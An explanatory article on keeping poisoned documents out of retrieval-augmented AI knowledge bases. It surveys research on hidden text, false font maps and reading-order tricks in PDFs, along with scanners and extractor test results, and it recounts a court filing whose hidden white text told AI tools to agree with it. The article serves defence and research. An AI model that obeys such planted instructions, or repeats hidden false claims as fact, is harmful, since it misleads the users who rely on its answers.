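# Keeping poisoned documents out of AI knowledge bases

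## How a poisoned document reaches an AI system's answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from a chosen set of documents instead of from its training alone. A knowledge base holds these documents as short passages. When someone asks a question, the system searches the knowledge base for passages that look relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. Companies use RAG for customer support, internal search and office assistants.

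Anyone who can get a document into the store can influence the answers, and security researchers call doing this deliberately "poisoning". *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on one such attack, lists Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages, shared documentation and third-party imports among the ways to get a document in. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the search software. Earlier work that the paper cites found that a single planted document can be enough to make the system give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing.

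Many of the defences operate around ingestion, the steps that turn a file into stored passages. Each defence can detect problems only from the information that still exists at the step where it runs.

### One brochure, from file to answer

Suppose a manufacturer keeps a knowledge base for its engineers and buyers, and a pump supplier emails a four-page PDF brochure. Besides words, the file contains fonts, colours, coordinates for each piece of text, images, descriptions of the images for blind readers, and metadata such as an author's name. The email adds some evidence about who sent it and when. A buyer who opens the brochure sees prices and pressure ratings laid out on a page. This is the human view, which *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) defines for Office files as whatever the application shows by default.

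An extractor, which RAG frameworks call a loader, then converts the file into plain text. Li describes three decisions in this step, which are much the same for a PDF as for an Office file. Selection determines which parts of the file to read, including whether to leave out parts that the page does not show. Interpretation determines whether to apply display rules, so a price that the file stores in full but displays in thousands can come out as either number. Serialization turns a two-dimensional page into a single sequence, so a two-column brochure can come out in the wrong order. The result is the extracted view, and any difference between it and the human view is an extraction divergence.

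Text extraction removes most formatting, and this is the loss that matters most to a defender. Some extractors keep headings and tables as simple markup, but colour, type size and position on the page are generally lost. A sentence in tiny white letters on a white background then comes out as the same plain text as a sentence in ordinary black print. Later steps can't tell the two apart unless someone keeps the original file and checks it.

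The PDF format makes the problem worse. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) explain that PDF uses separate mechanisms to draw letters and to recover their text, and doesn't require the two to agree. In all ten programs they checked, the extracted text differed somewhere from the program's own page images. Most pipelines extract text anyway because, by Li's estimate, it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the document and having a vision model read the images.

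Real systems split documents into chunks of limited size and index the chunks, as *Confundo* (2026), another paper on RAG poisoning, points out. Splitting loses context, for example when a price lands in one chunk and its expiry date in the next. It can also cut planted text in half and make it harder to retrieve, but this is a weak defence where chunks overlap. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web pages, uses chunk sizes of 256, 512 and 768 with an overlap of 128 (such sizes usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words). With those settings, any passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, and a false claim about a pump needs perhaps 20 tokens.

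Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Chunks on similar subjects get vectors that are close together. The vector roughly captures what the chunk is about, but it doesn't record whether the chunk is true, who wrote it, or whether anyone could see it on the page.

At insertion, the system writes the chunk and its vector into the knowledge base, usually with a file name and perhaps a page number. It doesn't store the covering email unless somebody designed a field for it. The knowledge base now holds the brochure's passages in the same form as passages from the company's own manuals. As Li notes, an indexed file can affect the answers other users receive later, and those users may never have seen the brochure.

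Weeks later, an engineer asks which suppliers offer a certified pump for 80 bar. The system embeds the question, ranks the chunks by how close they are to it, and keeps the top few (*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* keeps five by default). It leaves out the rest of the brochure and any document that would have contradicted it but ranked too low.

The software then pastes the surviving passages into the model's prompt. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that because this happens automatically, the model may treat the passages as trusted context. The engineer gets a fluent answer, possibly with a link to the brochure. If the decisive line was white text on a white background, an engineer who follows the link and looks for it will not see it. The attack works only on people who do not check, because the missing line is a useful clue.

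### Three kinds of poisoning

An attacker can plant an instruction or a claim in a document, and can hide it or leave it visible. A reviewer can see a visible instruction on the page, and a detector can find it in the text. Hidden instructions, hidden claims and visible claims need separate treatment.

The brochure contains a line of invisible text instructing any AI system to recommend this supplier, which works only if the model follows the instruction. This is instruction injection, which security writers usually call prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a document instead of the user's question.

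Hidden text can also make a false claim without giving any instruction. Li's example is a compliance report with a hidden sentence stating that the company holds a SOC 2 Type II certification, a credential for a company's security controls. Li gave the extracted text to three current models and asked whether the organisation had achieved any security certification. Each model answered yes, SOC 2 Type II, in all ten trials. With a clean version of the report, each answered every time that the text mentioned none. The models accurately reported what the text said, but the hidden claim was false. A detector that searches for commands would miss such a file. In a résumé study that Search Engine Journal described, more than 90% of the hidden insertions contained no explicit instruction.

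A poisoned document can state a false claim in plain sight. For example, a brochure might print, in normal type, a rating of 80 bar for a pump that fails at 50 bar. A person reading the page sees the same false rating that the software extracts from it.

A defence can catch an attack only if the data it examines contains some trace of the attack. The table shows whether defences meet this condition. It does not yet cover how well real tools perform.

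| Defence | Hidden instruction | Hidden false claim | False claim in plain sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan of formatting and metadata | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison of extracted text with the rendered page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detector for instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Check of claims against other records | Only if the text also states a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Source records and approval | If the source is doubtful | If the source is doubtful | If the source is doubtful |
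| Monitoring of answers | After the answers change | After the answers change | After the answers change |

The row on approval needs a qualification, because an approver who opens the brochure in a PDF viewer sees only the displayed page. Their signature isn't evidence that the brochure has no hidden text unless they also read the extracted text.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define what a safe extraction would have to achieve. V(D) is the set of claims that a person can see in a document D, and X_e(D) is the set of claims in the text that an extractor e produces from it.

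- Extraction is *sound* if X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Extraction is *complete* if X_e(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of a task.

In the experiments, a claim is material if including, omitting or contradicting it changes the answer to a question or the set of facts in a summary.

Soundness and completeness can fail separately. A brochure with a hidden certificate produces an unsound extraction even if every visible word comes through. If the extractor skips page footers, and the footer says that the pump must not exceed 50 bar, the extraction is incomplete although every sentence in it is accurate. Both properties fail if the extractor swaps columns and attaches each price to the wrong model of pump. The extraction is then unsound because it contradicts the page, and incomplete because the correct pairing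 is missing. A check that only compares vocabulary would miss this error, because no words have been added or lost.

Image descriptions appear in the extracted text but not in print. A description such as "Red pump on a white background" doesn't affect any buyer's decision, so the extraction is still sound. The description would become a problem if it also mentioned a safety approval.

A false claim in the visible text passes the tests for both soundness and completeness, because X_e(D) and V(D) both contain it. These tests check only the extraction, not whether the document's claims are true.

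Materiality is the difficult part of the definition to apply. Liu and Ming could decide which details were material because they chose the questions. A knowledge base's operator does not know what users will ask next year, and a detail that is trivial today, such as the country where the supplier casts its pump housings, may determine an answer later. A cautious operator would have to treat every number, name, date and negation as material and accept more false alarms. The human view, V(D), is not quite fixed either. Li defines it relative to a particular application because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently.

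People who build extractors have a similar standard for ordinary accuracy. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing, tests whether the output preserves "all and only" the content of the source, and its rules check for dropped text, invented text and wrong reading order. Its combined score gives reading order half the weight of text correctness. Such a score is useful for choosing between parsers but less informative about security, because an attacker needs only one line to get through, and a parser with an excellent average can still let that line through.

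### The 2025 test of RAG loaders

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, measured the effects of attacks on the loading step. They divided the attacks into two groups that correspond fairly well to the two properties. Content injection adds text that a reader cannot see, which breaks soundness. Content obfuscation distorts visible text so that the machine receives something else or nothing usable, which breaks completeness and sometimes soundness.

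Researchers built a toolkit that automates 19 techniques for hiding text in Word, HTML and PDF files and ran it against five popular document loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The researchers then tested six complete RAG systems, including pipelines they could inspect and closed commercial services such as Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and again reported high success rates. The tests on complete systems matter because a hidden sentence that survives extraction can still be lost in chunking, missed in retrieval or ignored by the model.

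The 74.4% figure, from July 2025, measures how loaders respond to techniques that researchers selected to fool them. It does not estimate how many documents in circulation are poisoned.

The average also covers large differences between techniques. *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a summary of the study by a consultancy that sells RAG security work, reports that two techniques succeeded every time: fonts whose drawn letters do not match the stored characters, and lookalike letters from other alphabets. Text in the file's metadata largely failed, probably because many loaders ignore metadata but have to return the body text, where the letters are altered. Loaders also differ from one another, and still did in 2026, when Liu and Ming found that six text-extraction pipelines exposed between 10 and 20 of 25 kinds of PDF divergence.

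The group's public code, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, includes a file scanner and a sanitiser that removes harmful content. According to the documentation, the scanner detects zero-width characters, lookalike letters, added accent marks, and control characters that change the direction of text. All four are changes to the characters, so a scanner can look for them in the extracted text alone. The list does not include zero-size or transparent text, which the same toolkit can insert. Those depend on formatting, which extraction discards, so a scanner has to look for them in the original file.

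### A court filing with hidden white text

A case from Connecticut involved single files with hidden text addressed to any AI tool a reader might use. It shows how people use such text in practice and how others notice it, though it was not a RAG attack because there was no knowledge base.

On 24 July 2026, a self-represented plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion in a state Superior Court. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the motion contained instructions in 3-point white type telling any AI model to make its output agree with the filing. The judge's decision, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, describes the text as "effectively invisible to a person reading the document" but ordinary text to software.

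The hidden text was discovered because two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others. 404 Media reports that someone working for the court noticed this, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say that Judge Walter Spader noticed it while reading on paper. The text was easy to recover once people knew where to look. For *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, a Tom's Hardware reporter copied the top of the motion into a word processor and could read the text there.

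The instructions had no effect. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and that the judge denied the motion from a printed copy. 404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. It ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was one trial with one model, and it tested only an instruction. A hidden false claim would have shown far fewer signs of manipulation.

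The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of whether the court used AI, and kept hiding messages in filings after a warning. On 6 August the judge held that the attempt was improper whether or not it had worked, citing a Brazilian decision from May on similar white text. According to Bush and Gray, the ruling is apparently the first US sanction for a prompt injection aimed at a court.

As a penalty, the plaintiff lost access to electronic filing and must now submit everything on paper. This is also a crude technical defence, because white text does not print and so will not appear in a scan of the page. The plaintiff told 404 Media that light-grey text could still survive printing and scanning. That is a fair objection, because software that reads text from page images can pick up faint print that a person overlooks.

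## What text extraction reveals and what it lets through

The Tom's Hardware reporter recovered the white text in the Connecticut motion by copying it into a word processor. Security guidance often recommends doing this systematically. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives the example of a résumé with white-on-white text telling the model to recommend the candidate. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends using "text extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content" and validating every document before it enters the knowledge base. OWASP released a new edition of its list in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this category of risk is still on it.

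Ordinary extractors already ignore most formatting, which is why the white text in the résumé reaches the model. The advice to "ignore formatting" therefore makes sense as a countermeasure only if somebody looks at the extracted text before the model gets it.

### Extraction for inspection and extraction for ingestion

The same text extraction software can be used for inspection, where its output goes only to a reviewer or a checking program, or for ingestion, where its output goes into the knowledge base.

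Suppose the pump supplier's brochure contains a line, in white text on a white background, claiming that the pump is certified for 80 bar. A reviewer who extracts the text and compares it with the visible page will find the hidden line. A loader may extract exactly the same text, but it adds the line to the knowledge base without comparing it with the page.

Inspection and ingestion have opposite requirements for text extraction. An inspection tool should return all the text that any program might recover from the file, including text outside the page edges and on layers that are switched off, because a reviewer can dismiss an irrelevant line in a few seconds. An ingestion tool should return only the text a person can see. An operator who uses the same tool with the same options for both will do one of them badly.

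The reviewer also needs to see the page itself. A hidden line about certification looks normal in the extracted text of a pump brochure, since brochures contain many such lines. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that hidden text is often suspicious because of how it reached the model, not because of its content. They generated 29,322 PDFs, 9,774 of them with hidden instructions, and found that PromptGuard, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, had low recall when it received only the extracted text.

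### How a PDF draws text and how software recovers it

White text is the easy case because extraction returns what is in the file. Other differences between the displayed and extracted text come from how PDFs store text.

A PDF page consists largely of drawing commands. To draw a letter, a command gives a character code, a number that selects a shape (a glyph) from a font. The code doesn't have to be the usual one for that letter. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) shows this with an untampered file, a page reading "Hello World!" saved as a PDF from Microsoft Word. The code that draws the "H" is the one that normally stands for an exclamation mark. The page looks right because the font inside the file has an H-shaped glyph for that code.

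This is enough to draw the text but not to search it. To recover the letter, software consults a table called /ToUnicode, which pairs each character code with one or more characters in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. In Allison's file the table pairs "!" with "H". A viewer looks up the code in the font and draws a shape, while an extractor looks it up in /ToUnicode and writes a character. In an untampered file the shape and the character match, but neither program checks that they do.

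PDFs separate the meaning of text from its rendered appearance for good reasons. *Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of the PDF standard ISO 32000-1, draws this distinction and lists searching, indexing and export as operations that need the meaning. For instance, many fonts draw "ff" as a single joined glyph. The /ToUnicode table maps that glyph back to two letters, so a search for "offer" finds the word.

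The same clause sets an order of priority for recovering characters:

1. If the font has a /ToUnicode table, use it.
2. If the font uses a standard encoding or standard glyph names, look up the characters from those.
3. If the font uses one of several registered character collections, mainly for East Asian scripts, look up the characters there.
4. If none of these methods works, the software may choose a character code for itself.

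An extractor that follows this order will use a false /ToUnicode table wherever it finds one. At the last step, each extractor decides for itself what to output. Allison's example, which involved no attacker, is a 2002 conference paper that is easy to read on screen but lacks a proper mapping. Text copied from it in Adobe's reader came out as nonsense, as did the output of pdftotext, a common command-line extractor. An OCR program, which works from the image of the page, produced slightly noisy but usable text.

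Another PDF mechanism, /ActualText, attaches replacement text to a stretch of the page instead of to a font. The example in Adobe's reference manual, as reproduced in VeryPDF's *Document Interchange*, is the German word "Drucker", which the old spelling rules split across lines as "Druk-" and "ker". The replacement text restores the missing "c", so a search for "Drucker" finds the word.

The accessibility uses matter more in practice. Scanning software often runs OCR on a paper document and adds the recognised words as invisible text over the image, so that people can select and search them. OCR makes mistakes, and PDF Association's *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors* recommends using /ActualText to correct them for blind people who use screen readers. A file that follows this advice contains both invisible text and replacement text, which look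 like warning signs but are there to help readers. A knowledge base that rejected every such file would lose well-prepared scans.

Extractors differ in how they treat replacement text. Another part of the manual that VeryPDF reproduces allows, but does not require, some programs to use the replacement and ignore the text underneath it. Many programs read the underlying text instead.

PDFium, the PDF engine in the Chrome browser, used to ignore replacement text containing characters that the current font could not represent. In *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, a note explaining a change to the code, PDFium's developers guess that this check may have been meant to stop phishing. They removed it because a malicious file could easily get around it and it caused problems for legitimate files. That seems right for a browser, but it means that a company using such an engine to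 fill a knowledge base has to do its own checking.

### Four families of divergence

Liu and Ming catalogued 25 ways the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page. They call each one an extraction gap and sort the gaps into four families.

| Family | Gaps | Example of what the page shows | Example of what an extractor returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic override | 3 | SAFE | FRAUD |
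| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing | A whole paragraph |
| Reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font decoding | 8 | ABC | CAB |

In a semantic override, the /ToUnicode table or the /ActualText entry contains the wrong text. The brochure might show "Maximum pressure: 50 bar" in normal black type while an extractor returns "Maximum pressure: 80 bar".

Plain extraction can't reveal this change. A reviewer who reads the extracted text finds a complete, sensible sentence about pressure where one belongs, with no extra line to notice as there was with the white text. A filter that strips invisible text can't help either, because all the text on the page is visible. Someone has to compare the extracted text with the visible page to see that one has "80" where the other has "50". A change in a font's table affects every use of the same code in that font, so it may leave odd numbers or misspelt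 words elsewhere, but a reviewer can't rely on that.

Hidden text is the family most people think of. It includes text that is white, transparent, extremely small, outside the page, covered by something else, or on a layer that is switched off. Allison points out that many kinds of files contain such text by accident, for example when a designer covers an old price with a white box and the price stays in the file.

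Reading-order gaps arise because a PDF can store text in any order. In the table's example, a person reads across the two columns, but the file stores the whole left column before the right one. This is very common in legitimate files. The PDF Association shows a page where the words "final check" are visible, but most search tools, including Adobe Acrobat, can't find the phrase because the file stores the text in a different order.

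Font-decoding gaps occur where the font information is incomplete or malformed. Viewers still draw the page correctly, but some extractors return internal glyph names, some return Chinese characters in place of English letters, and some return nothing. In the table's example, the extractor returns the right letters in the wrong order. A check that counts letters would miss this, but one that compares the sequence with text read from the page image would detect the difference between "CAB" and "ABC". Liu and Ming therefore go too far when they write that a check based on comparing differences can't detect the error.

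### Tests of sixteen PDF programs

To find the gaps, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard. They had a language model propose places where drawing a page and extracting its text might give different results, and treated the proposals as guesses to test. This produced 532 groups of test files. Open-source PDF engines disagreed with one another on 154 of the groups, and in 72 of those they disagreed about the extracted text. Merging the groups that shared an underlying cause left the 25 gaps, which are not an exhaustive list. Fourteen of the gaps had no direct counterpart in the earlier research on PDFs and language models that Liu and Ming surveyed.

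The researchers then made a one-page PDF for each gap, most with a meaningless marker that readers could not see, and ran all 25 files through 16 programs. Ten of the programs can both draw a page and extract its text. The researchers compared each of these programs' text with its own page image, first using OCR and then looking at every image themselves. Each program's text differed from its own images, so the choice of viewer can't explain the mismatches. The other six programs produce text for RAG systems and similar software, and for these the researchers checked whether the false text appeared in the output.

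| Programs that draw and extract | Gaps exposed | Text pipelines | Gaps exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| Ghostscript | 11 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Xpdf | 12 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDF.js | 15 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Foxit | 16 | Docling | 18 |
| Poppler | 17 | PyPDF | 20 |
| PDFBox | 18 | | |
| MuPDF | 19 | | |
| PDF Expert | 19 | | |
| Pdfium | 22 | | |

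A low number in this table doesn't necessarily mean that a program extracts text reliably, because the researchers recorded a crash or an empty result as a failure, not as an exposed gap. Several of the font-decoding files failed this way in Acrobat. A program can therefore be sound, in that it returns no false text, but incomplete because it loses true text, and that loss doesn't raise its count of exposed gaps.

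For a defender, which kinds of hidden text got through matters more than the totals. White text appeared in the output of nine of the ten drawing programs and all six text pipelines, so the common advice is sound for white text, since almost any extractor will show it to a reviewer. Text placed outside the page appeared in the output of only three of the ten drawing programs, but PyPDF and PDFMiner returned it, as they did all 11 kinds of hidden text. A reviewer who copies text out of one of the other seven programs would not see the hidden line, but a loader built on PyPDF would still store it.

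PyPDF exposed 20 gaps and Acrobat 9, so there are at least 11 gaps where PyPDF returned the false text and Acrobat did not. Copying text out of Acrobat is probably the most natural way for an office worker to inspect a PDF, but it is a poor guide to what a PyPDF loader will store. Liu and Ming found differences even between Adobe's own products, with desktop Acrobat and the cloud extraction service each exposing gaps that the other doesn't. Reviewers therefore have to inspect the output of the loader in use, even if they also check the document with other tools.

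OpenDataLoader was the only extractor in the group to advertise filters against prompt injection, so it comes closest to the other half of OWASP's advice, which is to use a tool that detects hidden content. In the configuration tested, it removed nearly invisible small text, text squashed to zero height and text on switched-off layers. It let through the other eight kinds of hidden text, including white text, as well as the false /ToUnicode table and two of the three reading-order gaps. The filters help, but the extracted text can't be assumed to match what a reader sees on the page.

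Office files have the same problem as PDFs. Li found 31 channels through which text that differs from what a person sees can get past extractors.

### The same model through different routes

A false line in the extracted text does harm only if it changes an answer. Liu and Ming tested this on seven commercial services that accept PDFs, using the models available through their official programming interfaces (APIs) in March 2026. They put each gap between the page and the extracted text in a realistic one-page document, then asked for a short summary or asked a question with a short answer. None of the planted text gave instructions. In one document, the page shows the review code LARK-27 but the extracted text has LARK-27XQ9, and the attack succeeds if the service gives the longer code.

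Every service exposed some of the 25 gaps, from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A gap counted as exposed if any of ten attempts worked. This rule favors the attacker, but a stricter one would have changed little, because 65 of the 69 successful combinations of gap and service in the summary tests worked at least eight times out of ten, as did 96 of the 100 in the question tests.

The researchers also ran matched controls, in which they removed the gap from each document but kept the visible page and the question the same. They tested 36 pairings of a gap with a task on seven services, five times each, for a total of 1,260 runs. No service produced the attacker's claim or answer in any of them, so the models had not made up the false answers in the original tests or guessed them from the visible text. When a summary in the original tests contained the planted claim, the researchers read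 the summary to check that the service was presenting the claim as part of the document and not warning about it.

These services answer questions about an uploaded file without retrieving it from a large store, so their results apply less directly to RAG than the results for the six text pipelines do.

For the same model, the service results differed depending on how the file reached it.

| Model | Vendor's API | Web chat | Cloud host |
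| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | Not reported |

The other two services, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen, each exposed 17 gaps through the API and fewer in web chat, although the Qwen comparison involves two different models. A vendor's chat page is not always safer than its API. Sonnet 4.6 was worse in chat, GPT-5.4 was slightly better, and Gemini 3 went from 12 gaps through the API to none in chat, probably because the chat product was reading images of the pages. This protection disappeared in a test with a much longer document.

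The tests on Anthropic's models suggest that a more capable model is no better at seeing through the trick. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a good deal in ability, but all three exposed the same 15 gaps, probably because they share the software that reads the PDF. If that software passes on only "80 bar", even a more capable model has no reason to suspect the text.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 exposed the same 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three that disappeared were off-page text, near-zero font size and zero-height text. The Azure version of GPT-5.4 also lacked those three gaps, plus one involving reading order. Both changes look like filters for text with an impossible position or size, and both left the semantic overrides in place. Vendors can make or undo such changes without notice, so all these figures apply only to the versions tested.

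Running the model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem either. The researchers tested two popular programs for local models, and the false text reached the model's input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. They didn't check the models' answers in these tests. Both programs ignored /ActualText, more by luck than by design, so the two gaps that depend on it had no effect.

An operator can find out which extraction software a product uses by feeding it harmless test files. Liu and Ming built a four-page PDF whose extracted text was different in each of the 16 programs. Two short documents were enough to tell apart seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular framework for building RAG systems. On a closed commercial product, the result is only a strong hint, since the vendor may clean up the text after extraction, but it is better evidence than what the product displays. In one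 test, Kimi's chat page listed a version of PyPDF as the software used, but Kimi's answer didn't fit PyPDF's output.

### What it means when extractors agree

Since extractors differ so much, it seems natural to run two or three on every file and compare the results, on the theory that if they agree, the text is probably right.

Comparing the output of two extractors exposes some families of attack. Extractors that sort text by its position on the page will disagree with those that follow the order in the file. In the reading-order tests, between one and three of the six text pipelines returned the wrong order. Font-decoding gaps are even easier to spot. On one test file whose page reads "ABC", three of the seven LangChain loaders returned "ABC", one "CAB", two a string of glyph names, and one nothing. In the /ActualText tests, five of the ten drawing programs returned the false replacement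 text, but none of the six text pipelines did. Comparing two text pipelines would therefore show no disagreement, though both would be right.

Comparing the output of different tools is a poor way to detect a false /ToUnicode table. All six text pipelines returned the false text, as did seven of the ten drawing programs. An operator could run PyPDF, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured on the brochure, get "80 bar" six times, and conclude that the pump is rated for 80 bar, although the page shows 50. White text gives the same result, with all six returning a sentence that nobody can see on the page. PyPDF and PDFMiner both returned the planted text for at least 12 of the 25 gaps.

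Agreement between extractors is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and they aren't. Some extractors share code. For example, pdfplumber is built on PDFMiner, which is why Liu and Ming left LangChain's pdfplumber loader out of their comparison. Running both is largely running the same program twice. A false /ToUnicode table also causes the same errors in extractors written by separate teams, because they all follow a standard that puts that table first, and the more closely they follow it, the more reliably they return the same wrong text. Most extractors also read text objects from the file and make little or no attempt to determine whether a person could see them.

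Thienpreecha and Subramanian used agreement between extractors in the opposite way. When they built their collection of PDFs with hidden instructions, they ran at least two extraction methods on each file to confirm that the hidden text came through. If it did, they counted the file as a successful attack file. To confirm that the text was hidden, they had to render the page and inspect the image.

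So agreement shows that the text in the file is easy to decode. It doesn't show that the text matches the page.

Disagreement is more informative, but it has many innocent causes. Some PDFs don't store spaces, so extractors have to infer them from the gaps between letters. Allison notes that this sometimes produces errors like "H ello world". If a font isn't included in the file, an extractor may borrow one from the computer it runs on, so the same extractor can return different text on two machines. Headers, footers and tables add more differences. Flagging all of these would flag a large share of ordinary business documents, so an operator has to filter out trivial differences first. Liu and Ming ignored differences in spacing when they searched for disagreements, and still treated the ones they found only as leads to follow up.

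A majority vote among extractors doesn't settle a disagreement. An extractor that uses an /ActualText entry is right if the entry corrects an OCR mistake and wrong if the entry is malicious, however many other extractors ignore it. The extracted texts look much the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to open the page to find out which one it is.

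## Scanning formatting, metadata and invisible characters

An operator can't open every file that arrives and compare it with its extracted text, so they need a quick way to choose which files to open. A static scan reads a file's internal structure, without rendering the page, and looks for conditions that can hide or replace text. In a PDF, it reads the drawing commands and font tables before extraction discards most of that information. It would find the white line in the pump brochure, whatever its wording, because the command that draws the line sets the text colour to white.

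### What a scan of a PDF checks

| Property | Condition that raises a flag | Harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Text in the same colour as whatever lies behind it | Leftover template text |
| Size | Text with almost no height or width | A large drawing shrunk to fit a page |
| Position | Text outside the page edges or the visible region | A cropped page |
| Opacity | Fully transparent text | Watermarks and OCR layers |
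| Rendering mode | A setting that leaves no ink on the page | OCR layers |
| Layers | Text on a switched-off layer | Drawings with one layer per language |
| Replacement text | An /ActualText entry | Hyphenated words and OCR corrections |
| Font maps | A missing or unusual /ToUnicode table | Papers made with LaTeX |

Invisible content often has harmless causes. Wermelinger (2025), a software engineer at a PDF company, said in *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, that invisible content is "omnipresent" in PDFs.

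A colour check has to compare text with its background, because white text on a dark blue banner is legible. The scanner therefore has to work out what earlier commands painted behind the text. The software company OneOffTech points out in *Ultraviolet* that no font size cleanly separates hidden text from visible text. Text is illegible at half a point and becomes readable gradually as the size increases. A low threshold misses some text that nobody would notice, and a high one flags footnotes. The Connecticut motion used 3-point type, so a check for near-zero size would miss it, but a colour check would catch it.

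Font maps are the hardest to check. An odd pairing in a /ToUnicode table doesn't prove tampering, since the harmless "Hello World!" file had one too. A scan can flag an unusual table without rendering the text, but to confirm that the page shows "50" where the table gives "80", it has to check the shapes the font draws.

### The Split-View scanner

Liu and Ming catalogued PDFs whose visible page and extracted text differ, which they call split-view PDFs, and built a static scanner to detect them. The scanner has rules for all four families of divergence and doesn't search for particular words. On 4,722 academic papers, it took under 0.3 seconds per PDF on average. Rendering the same papers and reading the images with OCR took over 20 seconds each on the same hardware.

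Each of the 25 test files set off the rule written for it. This shows that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't measure recall, because the same researchers made the files and the rules. They also tried seven samples from the PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit, an open-source project by other developers, and the scanner flagged five. The two it missed carried their text in metadata and in zero-width characters, for which it has no rules. The toolkit's own scanner flagged six of the 25 test files, all of which used hidden text.

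To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran their scanner on the academic papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web, and treated both collections as harmless.

| Family | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, high confidence | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Font decoding | 6.81% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Reading order | 3.08% | 0.00% | 1.53% | 0.00% |
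| Hidden text | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.28% |
| Semantic override | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

"High confidence" means the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap, not that the file is malicious. Reading-order findings never reach this level because columns and tables are so common.

The rates for semantic overrides and hidden text are low enough for a person to review every finding. The hidden-text rate is lower than might be expected, since many scanned documents have an invisible OCR layer. An operator with many scans should check how the rules treat these layers before relying on that rate.

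The 6.81% for font decoding amounts to about 320 papers. LaTeX, the typesetting system behind most papers in computer science, often embeds fonts without a reliable /ToUnicode table, so extractors must infer the characters. Many of these fonts are Type 3, which define each letter as a small set of drawing commands. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 high-confidence font findings, and all were harmless. A sample of that size can't rule out a malicious share of up to about 10%, though nothing suggests that the share in published conference papers is close to that.

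These flags are still useful because an extractor's guess can be wrong, which leaves garbled text in the knowledge base even without an attack. But an operator who blocked every flagged file would reject about one academic paper in 15. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner for triage, with flagged files sent to a slower check against the rendered page.

Scanning 10,000 academic papers would take under 50 minutes. If their finding rates matched those in the table, at most about 1,000 would need rendering and OCR, which would take around 5.6 hours. Rendering all of them would take more than 55 hours. But a file that the scanner wrongly passes never gets the slower check.

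The conference reviewers who accepted the paper objected that an operator can't adjust the rules to trade more false alarms for fewer missed attacks, or the reverse. They also noted that a PDF may contain one of the gaps without being risky to give to a model. Triage addresses the second objection better than the first.

A learned detector can be adjusted in this way, but structure alone may not give it enough information. Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained detectors on the drawing commands in PDFs they had generated, then tested them on files with hidden instructions and on harmless files, some made from the same originals. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. A simple model (logistic regression) scored 0.502, and 0.499 after the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so it had learned almost nothing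 useful. A stronger model scored 0.651, and a set of fixed rules scored 0.623.

A detector that used both the structure and the extracted text scored 0.960. It missed 2 of 973 attacks and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%). All the documents were synthetic single pages, and the detector did worse than chance at ranking one unfamiliar type of attack above its harmless counterpart. Still, the large gap between the scores suggests using structure to find hidden text and then reading that text before deciding what to do.

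### Filters built into extractors

An extractor can also run such checks itself and drop the text that fails them. OpenDataLoader automatically filters several kinds of content, including transparent text, zero-size text and off-page content, according to its documentation. In Liu and Ming's test, its filters stopped only three of the 11 kinds of hidden text.

| Kind of hidden text | Result in the tested configuration |
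| --- | --- |
| Near-zero font size | Removed |
| Zero-height text | Removed |
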